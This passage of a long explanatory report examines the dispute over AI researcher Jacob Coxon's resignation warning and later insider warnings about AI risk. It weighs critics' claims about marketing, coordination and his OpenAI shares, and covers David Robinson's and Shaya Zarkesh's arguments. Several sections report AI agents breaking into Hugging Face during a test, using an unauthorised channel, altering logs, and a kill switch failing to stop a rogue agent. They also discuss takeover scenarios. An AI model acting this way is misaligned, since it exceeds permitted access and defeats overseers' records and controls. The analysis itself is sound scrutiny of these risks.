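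Governments were less receptive. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the American executives' worries as "fearmongering".

### What followed the thread and what it caused

The Hindustan Times profile says a global reckoning over AI "all started with a guy nobody had ever heard of". It also compares Coxon to someone who lit a match to a growing pile of worrying developments, which fits the order of events better.

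Much of the apparent support for Coxon's warning predated his thread. Huamani says Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and the blogger paddo says Sanders was already drafting his bill. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was more than a month old. According to Reporter.gr, Altman had told G20 officials the week before that things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted quickly. In paddo's account, Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" is listed among the replies that confirmed Coxon's account. Pachocki had probably written those words before the thread, however, because they also appear in Reporter.gr's summary of the Wall Street Journal article, which came out shortly before it.

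Amodei's essay is the hardest case. It appeared four days after the thread, and Coxon's audience may have persuaded Amodei to publish it sooner or word it more strongly. But the events it discussed happened independently of Coxon, and Amodei and other Anthropic executives had already called for the industry to slow down. Dated drafts of the essay, or an account from someone who worked on it, could show whether the thread changed anything. Similar evidence could clarify whether the thread influenced Altman's staff meeting and the proposals in Britain. A politician who had opposed regulation and said that the thread had changed his mind would be stronger evidence than statements from people who already supported regulation.

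The thread's effect on Anthropic's own staff is the easiest to establish. Hubinger answered Coxon by name and Marks wrote in direct response to him, so they would hardly have published those posts that night if he had not resigned. Amodei's remark to CNN was also about Coxon. Coxon got all three to state views they already held to an audience far larger than AI researchers usually have, and Hubinger's reply then became a news story.

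## The case against Coxon: marketing, coordination, money and untestable claims

Opponents of AI regulation began questioning Jacob Coxon's motives within a day of his resignation thread. Some suspected him of promoting Anthropic, others said that advocacy groups had staged his exit, and people disputed how long he had worked there. In November, critics turned to the OpenAI shares he still owned. They have good grounds for doubting what he said on television about who had helped him. Most of their other objections concern his judgement or other people's interests, and only the complaint that nobody can test a forecast of extinction is about the warning itself.

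### Fear as advertising

Allum Bokhari argued in Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that talk of doom raises Anthropic's value. Townhall (2026), another conservative site, called such talk "a genius marketing tactic" for AI companies. The reasoning is that investors will value a company more highly if they think its product is powerful enough to end civilisation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. It did so in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper that carried an interview with Coxon by the news agency AFP.

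Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Mint reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares began vesting only after six. His public statements also did little to promote the company. On Anthropic's first day of trading, he stood outside its headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. He told AFP it was "insane" that for-profit companies were building this technology, and that Anthropic should refuse to automate its own research.

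Coxon's reply doesn't account for the shares he still owned in OpenAI, his other former employer. If frightening talk makes the whole industry look more valuable, he could have profited from those shares. But he had also written that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and a ban would presumably hurt both companies' share prices. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, less than the sale price implied, but investors had many reasons to buy or sell, so the share price doesn't settle the argument either.

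A more serious version of the argument is that established companies may welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article defending the White House AI adviser David Sacks, makes this case and compares AI licensing to occupational licensing, where firms already in the market help write the rules that later entrants must meet. Dario Amodei had proposed in his essay on pacing that leading companies coordinate and that regulation bind any developer unwilling to join. According to the newsletter article, open models, which anyone can download and run, would suffer most. Their developers cannot recall them or monitor their use, so a rule requiring either would exclude them.

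Legislators should take that argument seriously when they design rules, for example by asking what a rule would cost a small developer. But the argument applies even if Coxon was sincere, and the newsletter accepts that many of the researchers probably are. A danger is also no less real because a company benefits from warnings about it, just as locksmiths benefit from fear of burglary whether or not burglaries in the area are rising.

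### Who helped to spread the thread

In a thread on 9 September, which Townhall reproduced, Parker Thayer called the resignation the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer is a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates the funding of non-profits.

The timing supports part of this. The Wall Street Journal's exclusive appeared before the thread, so Coxon must have briefed the newspaper beforehand. The first three AI policy accounts to repost him belonged to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth belonged to Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, who reposted him about 27 minutes after the thread appeared.

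Critics then turned to funding. *Follow the Power* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The newsletter lists a further $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and the article does not explain how the two organizations are connected. It also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

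Coxon has acknowledged consulting members of the AI safety community, so it is unsurprising that some of them were ready to share his post. Companies also give reporters news in advance on condition that they hold it until an agreed time. The evidence does show that the attention to his post was not spontaneous, but it does not suggest that the people who helped him were insincere. Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth two years earlier to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

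Joe Benton, one of the colleagues who supported Coxon, was also less independent than he might have seemed. He called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", but the two had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Wall Street Journal profile that Hindustan Times republished. Benton had also left Anthropic in late August, before Coxon resigned. This doesn't affect the statements by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there.

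Politicians also responded quickly, but they could have done so without being part of a plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence five days before the thread. Sanders cited Coxon the morning after the thread, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois followed 42 minutes later. A senator with a bill ready would naturally quote a famous new witness, and Sacks himself said he did not think Sanders had planned it. Althouse (2026) worried in a blog post, *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, that help from Democrats would turn the question into a left-right contest, as had happened with climate change.

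### The scholarship and the infiltration theory

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked towards AGI for decades, thinks the plan began much earlier. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry and then chose the moment for a public exit. (A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.)

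Goertzel's evidence comes from Coxon's background. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics, which has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Goertzel puts the amount at $20,159, based on the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but calls the exact figure "online gossip at this point" because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, had for years advised young people to join AI labs and change them from within.

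Goertzel is right that Coxon feared AI before his career began. Coxon read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, and it helped convince him that AI could threaten human survival. Knowing this helps readers see which community shaped his views, and that he was not a programmer who suddenly realised what he had built.

An infiltration plan would require more than that, and what people remember of Coxon at OpenAI is evidence against one. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns. A friend had tried to persuade him to stop doing pretraining because it might endanger the world, and he carried on. An undercover activist might also do this to avoid suspicion, but if both open activism and its absence count as signs of a plot, nothing in Coxon's career could count as evidence against it.

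Sacks suggested on the *All-In* podcast that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. *Follow the Power*, which otherwise supports Sacks, declined to endorse this and said that the fellowship and scholarship "fit either story". Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", so Goertzel's theory is about a sincere activist with a good sense of timing. Such a person might select evidence that suits his cause, so listeners have reason to check his account against other people's, as they would with an executive defending a product.

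### The firm DEY. and "Not at all"

The most damaging criticism concerns what Coxon said about the help he had. On 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all."

On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires had spoken to two people familiar with the matter and seen an email in which the firm tried to arrange an interview. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' requests for comment, and the firm does not publicly list him as a client.

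It is unclear when the firm started working with Coxon, and the timing matters. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) dates the email to 9 September, the day after the thread. Asianet Newsable's wording could mean instead that 9 September was the date of the proposed interview, in which case DEY. might have written earlier. Coxon's answer was plainly false if the firm was involved before the thread, but if it became involved only on the 9th, it might have offered its services after seeing the thread, perhaps even after he had spoken to Baier.

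A source also told Pirate Wires that DEY. had arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If true, the firm knew about the resignation before the public did. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the publication's summary on a conservative forum. This is the strongest allegation in Pirate Wires' report, but the summary attributes it to only one anonymous person.

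Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before posting it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did so after publishing it. Althouse noticed how much the words "organizations" and "before" left out. The narrower statement may be true, but it is not what he had told Baier, who had asked about third parties in general and the whole process of going public.

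Coxon's answer, "Not at all", was misleading even if Pirate Wires was wrong about DEY. By his own account, he had sought advice from the AI safety community and organised a group chat. He had also given a newspaper the story in advance. He may have thought he was being asked whether somebody had recruited or paid him, and inexperienced speakers can easily give careless answers on television. A full account of when he first contacted DEY, and who was paying for its work, would show whether he had been careless or dishonest. Sacks had hoped to question him about the arrangements on *All-In*, but Coxon, who had asked to appear, cancelled that morning.

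The founder of Pirate Wires, Mike Solana, has also been an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Readers might reasonably want to see the email for that reason, but his job isn't evidence that the report is wrong. DEY.'s client list calls for the same caution, since it includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book on superintelligence is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. A firm that represents both of them probably doesn't choose its clients based on a single doctrine.

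Coxon answered the general suspicion by writing, "I'm real and these are my real beliefs." A reader of Althouse's blog objected that people in a coordinated campaign can believe every word of it. The reader was right, and for the same reason, the fact that Coxon had help doesn't show that he was a fraud. But a misleading answer about the campaign does weaken his claim that executives privately admit to fears they hide from the press. He named no executives, so the public had only his word for those conversations. His reliability matters much less to his argument about competition between labs, which anyone can assess.

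### Four months or less than two

Townhall reported that Coxon had spent, "by most accounts", less than two months at Anthropic. Its main evidence was a post by Jordan Schachtel reinstating this claim, which he had earlier withdrawn. He had traced a photograph of Coxon to a machine-learning conference on 8 July 2026, exactly two months before the resignation. Speakers on *All-In* had heard estimates from six weeks to three months.

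Coxon says he worked at Anthropic for four months, and Axios, RedState and NDTV all use that figure. On the present evidence, it is more likely to be right than the shorter one. The conference photograph could support the shorter period only if something in it showed that he had not yet joined Anthropic, and even then it would be weaker evidence than a contract or a payslip. If such a document showed that he had doubled the length of his employment, he would have lied about a simple fact, which would be much harder to excuse than a loose answer about third parties.

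Critics have a better argument, which is that even four months is a short time to learn how a company makes its most important decisions, and Coxon was not a senior employee. That is a good reason to be cautious about his generalisations on what Anthropic's leaders privately think. Townhall complained that he spoke like someone "deep in the executive suite". Hubinger and Marks, who knew the company better, confirmed that they and others there feared extinction, but they were describing beliefs that staff expressed openly, not accusing executives of hiding theirs.

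He spent much longer at OpenAI, joining in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI and staying until 2026. The Free Press Journal describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o and a co-author of research on how neural networks work internally. In late 2023 he tested an early version of the company's first reasoning model on a difficult crossword. He therefore knew how quickly models were improving and how their developers trained them. His work taught him less about alignment, which he did not work on until he moved to safety research at Anthropic a week before he left.

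Critics who emphasise Coxon's short stay at Anthropic also tend to forget that he criticised OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career. Even if they ignored everything he said about Anthropic, they would still have to answer his account of OpenAI.

### "I like money, bro"

On 9 November Coxon spoke at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence with Rob Reich, a political scientist. Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his OpenAI shares might damage his credibility. According to NDTV, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money."

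Reich told Coxon that he could take the moral high ground. Coxon agreed, and Reich pointed out that he wasn't doing so. Coxon said he would give the money away "if I thought for a moment that donating it would change anything". When Reich suggested that a donation would strengthen his moral authority, Coxon replied that Reich "could also stop asking the question". Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon said, "Yeah."

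People on social media ridiculed Coxon for accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives while waiting to profit from his shares in it, and their complaint was fair. He has not disclosed how many shares he owns, but OpenAI had just raised money at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, and his shares could be worth a great deal if it goes public in 2027 as planned. His excuse was also weak, because even if a large donation did nothing to OpenAI, it could pay the salaries of people working on the problem he considered so urgent.

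The shares are nevertheless poor evidence that he issued the warning for profit. An OpenAI shareholder who cared only about money would praise the company or keep quiet about its faults. Coxon was asking for agreements, and perhaps a ban, that would lower the value of his shares, though he may have thought these measures so unlikely that speaking out put little of his wealth at risk. In the exchange, he publicly admitted that he was willing to profit from something he condemned, when a more polished answer was available. DEY. had advised the Stanford institute that hosted him, but a communications firm is unlikely to have suggested the answer he gave.

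A few days later Coxon reversed course and promised to donate the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations. The blogger Zvi covered the news under the heading "If That's What It Takes". The Standard reports that Coxon did not name the recipients.

If he keeps the promise, the money he gives up will be evidence of his conviction, but he made it after public ridicule, when even someone who cared only about his reputation would have had reason to do the same. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement before the public knew about it, so his decision is better evidence of conviction. Coxon also told AFP that he plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps in AI safety research, and a donation to an organisation that later paid him a salary would cost him less than it appeared to. He could address both doubts by naming the organisations and publishing the transfers once he can sell.

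Even a completed donation would show only that he meant what he said. Suppose two researchers resign, each giving up shares worth $1 million. One leaves because she expects AI to kill everyone within ten years. The other thinks the danger is imaginary and leaves because her employer's safety rules are delaying medicines that could save millions of people. Their sacrifices are equally good evidence of sincerity, but the two researchers cannot both be right about the danger.

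### Why he built it, and whether he should have left

Coxon spent three years making AI models more capable while believing that such models might one day cause a catastrophe. A critic could conclude that he did not really believe it, or that he believed it and helped anyway for an interesting job and a good salary.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had worried about superintelligence but assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if that became necessary. His early years in the industry "felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime". Then models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected, and governments did not step in. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and later switched to safety research, but neither change removed his "feeling of impending doom".

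This explanation is coherent, and nothing published contradicts it, but it reflects poorly on his judgement. By his own account, he misjudged both the speed of the technology and the readiness of governments to control it, and he ignored a friend's warning about his work. Those errors are relevant to how much weight his current predictions deserve. However, he erred by being too complacent, so his record doesn't suggest that he tends to exaggerate danger.

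At Stanford, Coxon also said, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," explaining that he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. He did not rule out going back. Ten days later he told AFP that he would ideally like to do safety research but that there was "not enough time for that", and that only political action would slow the companies down. The two statements are hard to reconcile. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking aloud both times.

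NDTV pointed out that these doubts were about how best to reduce the danger, not whether it exists. But Coxon had ended his thread by appealing to researchers at the labs to think about what they were doing, so those considering resignation had some reason to be annoyed that he was now unsure about his own.

He also made a new accusation at Stanford, that frontier labs only "give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees do not leave en masse. In September he had described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere, and when Wired asked whether the company was cutting corners, he had answered, "No, not yet." The two positions are compatible, because a company can employ sincere safety researchers while its leaders make empty promises about speed. But the Stanford accusation is a claim about executives' motives, and he gave no evidence for it.

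### Testing a forecast of extinction

On *All-In*, Coxon's critics demanded data, reports or leaks that were not already public. In Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), a French translation of the segment, one speaker dismisses his claims as vague impressions. *Follow the Power* similarly criticized the press for treating a forecast as a disclosure. This is a fair criticism of the journalists but not of Coxon, who had promised no secrets.

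The more difficult problem is that nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction. If 2030 passes safely, someone who predicted disaster can move the date or say that the warnings worked. Estimates such as Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" are even harder to check, since he would expect survival to be the likelier outcome anyway. Because such forecasts are compatible with everything people could ever observe, people can't use them to judge whether the forecaster is any good.

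The best answer is to divide the forecast into steps that people can check before the last one. Coxon's fear depends on roughly four claims:

1. AI systems will take over most of the research that improves AI.
2. Progress will then accelerate enormously, "compressing decades of AI research into months", as he told AFP.
3. Developers will still be unable to make the resulting systems reliably pursue the goals they intend.
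4. A system with the wrong goals will have both a reason and the ability to kill people or take control from them.

Outsiders can test the first two by measuring how much research AI does and how fast new models improve, if the labs publish honest figures. Coxon also said that this process could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, and accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as next year. If progress has not accelerated by then, his timetable was wrong. But he used "potentially" twice in the sentence about 2027, which would let him deny that he had made a prediction. His record would be easier to judge if he had given a probability for each step.

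Researchers can partly test the third claim by examining how current models behave, and can challenge it by producing an alignment method that works. The fourth is the most theoretical. Goertzel, who rejects much of this reasoning, traces it to two ideas of Bostrom's. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost anything. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system pursuing nearly any goal hard enough will try to acquire resources and remove obstacles, because doing so helps with most goals. If instrumental convergence is right, AI agents should sometimes seek access or resources that nobody wanted them to have.

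The break-ins of summer 2026 partly fit that expectation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, though nobody had told them to. But an agent that breaks into a company's computers during a hacking exercise is very far from one that could defeat humanity, and ordinary failures of supervision explain much of what happened. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Someone can accept that conclusion without taking a position on extinction.

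Dividing the forecast into its four steps also shows where people disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, a worried researcher gives each step a 50 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then about 6 per cent. A sceptic who gives each step 10 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. The two can compare their reasons for each step and say in advance what evidence would change their figures. For example, if AI systems were doing nearly all AI research by 2028, the sceptic would have to raise the first figure a great deal but could still think the fourth step very unlikely.

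Such exercises don't make the percentages precise. But a confident prediction that AI will never escape human control is also a forecast about systems that don't yet exist. Sceptics should tell the public which step towards loss of control they think will fail, and how people could tell.

### Honesty, judgement and truth

Coxon's honesty is in question mainly because of his answer to Baier. The dispute over his time at Anthropic would also bear on his honesty if documents proved the shorter figure. His years in pretraining, his performance at Stanford and his second thoughts about leaving are evidence about his judgement. Legislators have reason to examine proposals from his supporters and from the companies carefully, given the supporters' funding and the companies' interest in regulation. Whether the warning is true depends on the steps in the forecast, which his critics have addressed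 least.

Readers who conclude that Coxon deceived Baier should stop relying on Coxon's unsupported account of what executives say in private. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan to align a superintelligence would still be just as worrying, because he made it under his own name and from his own knowledge of the work.

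## Warnings from other leavers, October to December 2026

Within days of Jacob Coxon's thread, a researcher from Anthropic and another from Google DeepMind spoke out. Over the next three months, insiders gave warnings in magazines, on video, before the New York City Council and on Australian television. The fullest arguments came from David Robinson, who announced in October that he had left OpenAI, and Shaya Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon but did not explain why until December. Neither seems to have reached as large an audience as Coxon, but reporters devoted more of their coverage to the two men's arguments, and Zarkesh confirmed one of Coxon's main claims about Anthropic.

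### A familiar story before the autumn

Journalists had treated these departures as a series for some time. In January 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI and called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) called that month's resignations "loud quitting". When Coxon left Anthropic, CNN called him "another AI employee" in its headline and told readers that his claims were "not new" and that such concerns were "becoming commonplace".

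CNN was right about the message. Adler had used the same gambling metaphor more than a year and a half earlier. Yet people displayed Coxon's thread on their screens more than 123 million times in its first 24 hours, according to Amuse on X, so a familiar warning can still find an enormous audience. CNN thought the thread had gained attention because Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, endorsed it. (The article also reversed Hubinger's estimate, giving the chance of extinction as under 10 per cent when he had written more than 10.)

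Seniority alone did not bring attention, though. A few hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast", and added that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) named Coxon in the headline and Clark only in the text. Clark's doubt was more surprising because he outranked Coxon and still worked at OpenAI, but he had not resigned or accused anyone.

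### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent more than three years at the company and had led transparency work on its safety team, so critics could not say he had barely arrived, as some had said of Coxon at Anthropic.

OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", Robinson wrote, in a passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The company calls this method iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises Robinson's objection that a company working this way is bound to have failures, because it deals with problems only after they appear. He added that the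 stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable. A chatbot that invents a quotation does limited harm, and its developers can correct it the next day, but they could not try again if people permanently lost control of an AI system.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had defended the method in their 2024 reply to Jan Leike. Outsiders had struggled to check Leike's complaint about computing power, but Robinson cited two events, the attack on Hugging Face in July and a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

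The testing organisation METR had investigated the July attack independently. According to Sky News Arabia's summary, it found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in, probably to learn how the test scored them. The agents had also altered some of the logs they could reach. Readers who distrust Robinson can therefore check his most important example without relying on him. Whether OpenAI's culture caused the attack is a matter of judgement, since careful companies also have accidents. But a second failure within months, this time of a device meant to stop a runaway agent, makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

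Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where a single broken part or human mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. Engineers achieve this largely through redundancy, which means having several safeguards against the same danger. Suppose, hypothetically, that two safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together about once in ten thousand attempts, but if the same weakness defeats both, the rate stays close to once in a hundred. The Hugging Face investigation provides a small example of redundancy working, because the agents' changes to the logs did not affect the separate conversation records that METR's investigators reviewed.

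The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers understand reactors well enough to list most of the ways they can fail, and AI developers cannot do that for a large model. Reactor parts also don't try to get round safeguards, whereas OpenAI's agents did get round their restrictions. Safeguards that would be independent in a power station might therefore fail together against a capable agent. This weakens the case for copying nuclear procedures exactly. But it strengthens Robinson's complaint that the labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although he thinks the possible harm is greater, because a company needs a wider margin of safety when it understands its technology less well.

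Aviation and nuclear power also learned many of their lessons from accidents. Tom's Hardware mentions thousands of deaths over hundreds of incidents, some more than half a century ago. A defender of OpenAI could argue that AI can become safe by trial and error too, but each of those accidents left people alive to investigate it and other aircraft and reactors to improve. Robinson was asking AI companies to adopt habits that other industries had already learned from those accidents.

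Some of his proposals could be carried out sooner than others. OpenAI could hire safety engineers from airlines or power stations this year. According to Sky News Arabia, he also called for ways to ensure that the most capable models behave safely even without direct human supervision. No lab knows how to do that yet, and doing it would come close to solving the alignment problem.

OpenAI replied that it had paused training. A company that pauses loses time to its rivals, so the pause is some evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously. It is a weaker answer to Robinson, because stopping after something has gone wrong is still a reaction to failure. Evidence that OpenAI anticipates failures would be a risk it had found in advance, with a record of what it changed before running the system.

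The essay appeared soon after Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had promised President Trump to "self-police" AI development. Robinson did not discuss regulation, according to Tom's Hardware, but under such an arrangement the public's protection depends mostly on companies' internal habits. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing down a "distraction". He said that companies already faced civil and criminal liability for rogue agents and that unsafe labs should shut. Liability gives companies good reason to avoid harms they can pay for, but it does much less to prevent the kind Robinson had in mind, which would be too large for any company to pay for.

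### "Nuclear-level" and "broken"

Bloomberg reported Robinson's argument fairly, and Deccan Chronicle's headline named something he wanted, which is unusual in coverage of resignations. But "nuclear-level safeguards" could make a hurried reader think of weapons and secrecy, when Robinson meant backup systems and planning. The headline also left out his comparison to aviation, which is more reassuring because millions of people fly without assuming that anyone who talks about aviation safety expects the end of the world.

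Tom's Hardware's headline referred to OpenAI's "broken" safety culture and connected his exit with the two incidents. The word "broken" doesn't appear in the passages the article quotes from his essay. It is a defensible summary of his view, but it could suggest that he was accusing people of carelessness. He had written that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". His concern was the method that had made the company successful, which is more troubling because it is harder to replace than careless staff.

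Robinson criticised his industry's temperament, saying that the moment required a humility that does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through "extreme confidence". He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, though OpenAI moved so fast that this was close to impossible. Coxon expressed a similar doubt at Stanford in November. Neither man seemed certain that gaining the freedom to speak was worth losing most of his influence over decisions.

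### Articles, videos, a hearing and a television programme

After the argument over Coxon's undisclosed help from a communications firm, it became more important to know who was behind each new warning. In some cases this was obvious. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wrote an article in Time under his own name, and the New York City Council, a public body, held a hearing on 5 October. A city has little power over how a company in California trains its models, but its council can put insiders' warnings on an official record, and the city can decide which AI systems its own departments use.

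Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, gathered the video testimonials at frominside.ai, and Reuters was the first to report on them. An organisation that already worries about losing control of AI will tend to look for speakers who share that worry. That does not make the speakers insincere, and several people describing their own experience on camera can be more persuasive than one anonymous source. But viewers cannot treat the collection as a survey of lab staff. To judge how typical the speakers are, they would need to know how many people Palisade approached, how many refused, and whether it left out any recorded testimonials.

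Alex Turner and Robinson appeared on the Nine network's Australian version of *60 Minutes*. Turner had evaluated the safety of AI at Google DeepMind until he left in June. Sky News Arabia led its report on the programme with his warning that AI systems might use biological laboratories to develop a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

Turner's warning was conditional on a future in which people had given AI systems wide powers, including running parts of government and the armed forces, and could no longer easily monitor how the systems used them. The public can watch for this, because a government that hands such authority to an AI system will usually leave a record in contracts, budgets or legislation. Legislators can also refuse to allow it. Turner's claim is therefore easier to act on than a bare percentage, although nobody can yet say how likely a system with those powers would be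 to misuse them.

Robinson discussed the July attack in the same programme. Pairing the interviews helps viewers understand why a safety researcher takes the pandemic scenario seriously, since OpenAI's agents had gone beyond what their developers allowed. It may also make the scenario seem closer than it is. OpenAI said the models had been running with relaxed controls. Designing and releasing a disease would also require different abilities and extensive access to the physical world.

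### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He worked on training AI systems to operate computers and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He dated *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* 26 November, revised it on 1 December and then posted it on X. He wrote that he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. Since leaving, he said, hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists had strengthened his doubts.

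Zarkesh admires the motives behind Anthropic. He believes that its founders sincerely wanted people who understood the risks of AGI to help build it, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he argues that employees who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Each compromise on safety then becomes easier to justify, because falling behind would let somebody worse take the lead. He was disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make any decision that risked its position.

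He gave two examples of safety policies that he thinks Anthropic dropped because of competition. The company had decided to end zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with its models, but then reversed the decision. (Records presumably make misuse easier to detect.) It had also removed from its main safety policy a commitment to unilaterally pause the development of new capabilities under certain conditions.

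Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had criticised the same change earlier in the autumn. His list of complaints, which thezvi printed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also included a comment he attributed to the company, "you can't do safety from second place." If Calvin reported it accurately, the company expressed almost exactly the belief Zarkesh describes. Amodei answered Calvin at length with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or favour, such as delaying a model called Mythos, supporting California's SB 53 and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi agreed that the losses were substantial, but thought the company had little choice in several cases.

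The dispute over the pause depends on what a pause by one company would achieve. If Anthropic stopped alone and less careful labs went on, the world might be no safer and would have lost a cautious developer at the front. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore have removed the promise. Zarkesh answers that the people making this argument are also the people whose work it justifies, so they have reason to distrust how convincing they find it. He includes himself, writing that it had been "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm, and that he did not understand how far motives had shaped his reasoning until he left.

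On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Zarkesh gave Anthropic credit for the delay, for admitting outside evaluators and for moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losing ground to competitors, but it is a weaker assurance than the old commitment, because outsiders could use a written promise to predict what the company would do next time and to criticise it for doing something else.

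### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated AI development by building more capable models, which Chinese developers learned from through distillation (training one model on the answers of another). Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic's success pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

These are claims about what would have happened without Anthropic, and he offered little evidence for them beyond his experience and reasoning. OpenAI and Google were already competing with each other and had far more money than Anthropic at the start. Evidence that either company changed its internal plans in response to an Anthropic model would support him. Testing his claim about distillation would require comparing Chinese models trained with and without Claude's answers. Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety,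 through a "race to the top" in which other labs adopt safety methods developed by a leading lab.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its rivals keeps this from happening. In later passages of the letter, summarised by the Chinese technology site IThome from a Business Insider report, he recalls that he used to describe the company's culture as a hive mind and did not notice that it was turning potential partners into enemies. He argues that a lab will find it hard to lead others by example if it has alienated them.

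His main example is a disclosure by OpenAI. The company had published the perplexity of its base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability pᵢ at each of N places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI suggested that tracking this number could help the industry pace itself. Labs might, for example, agree to limit how fast it falls.

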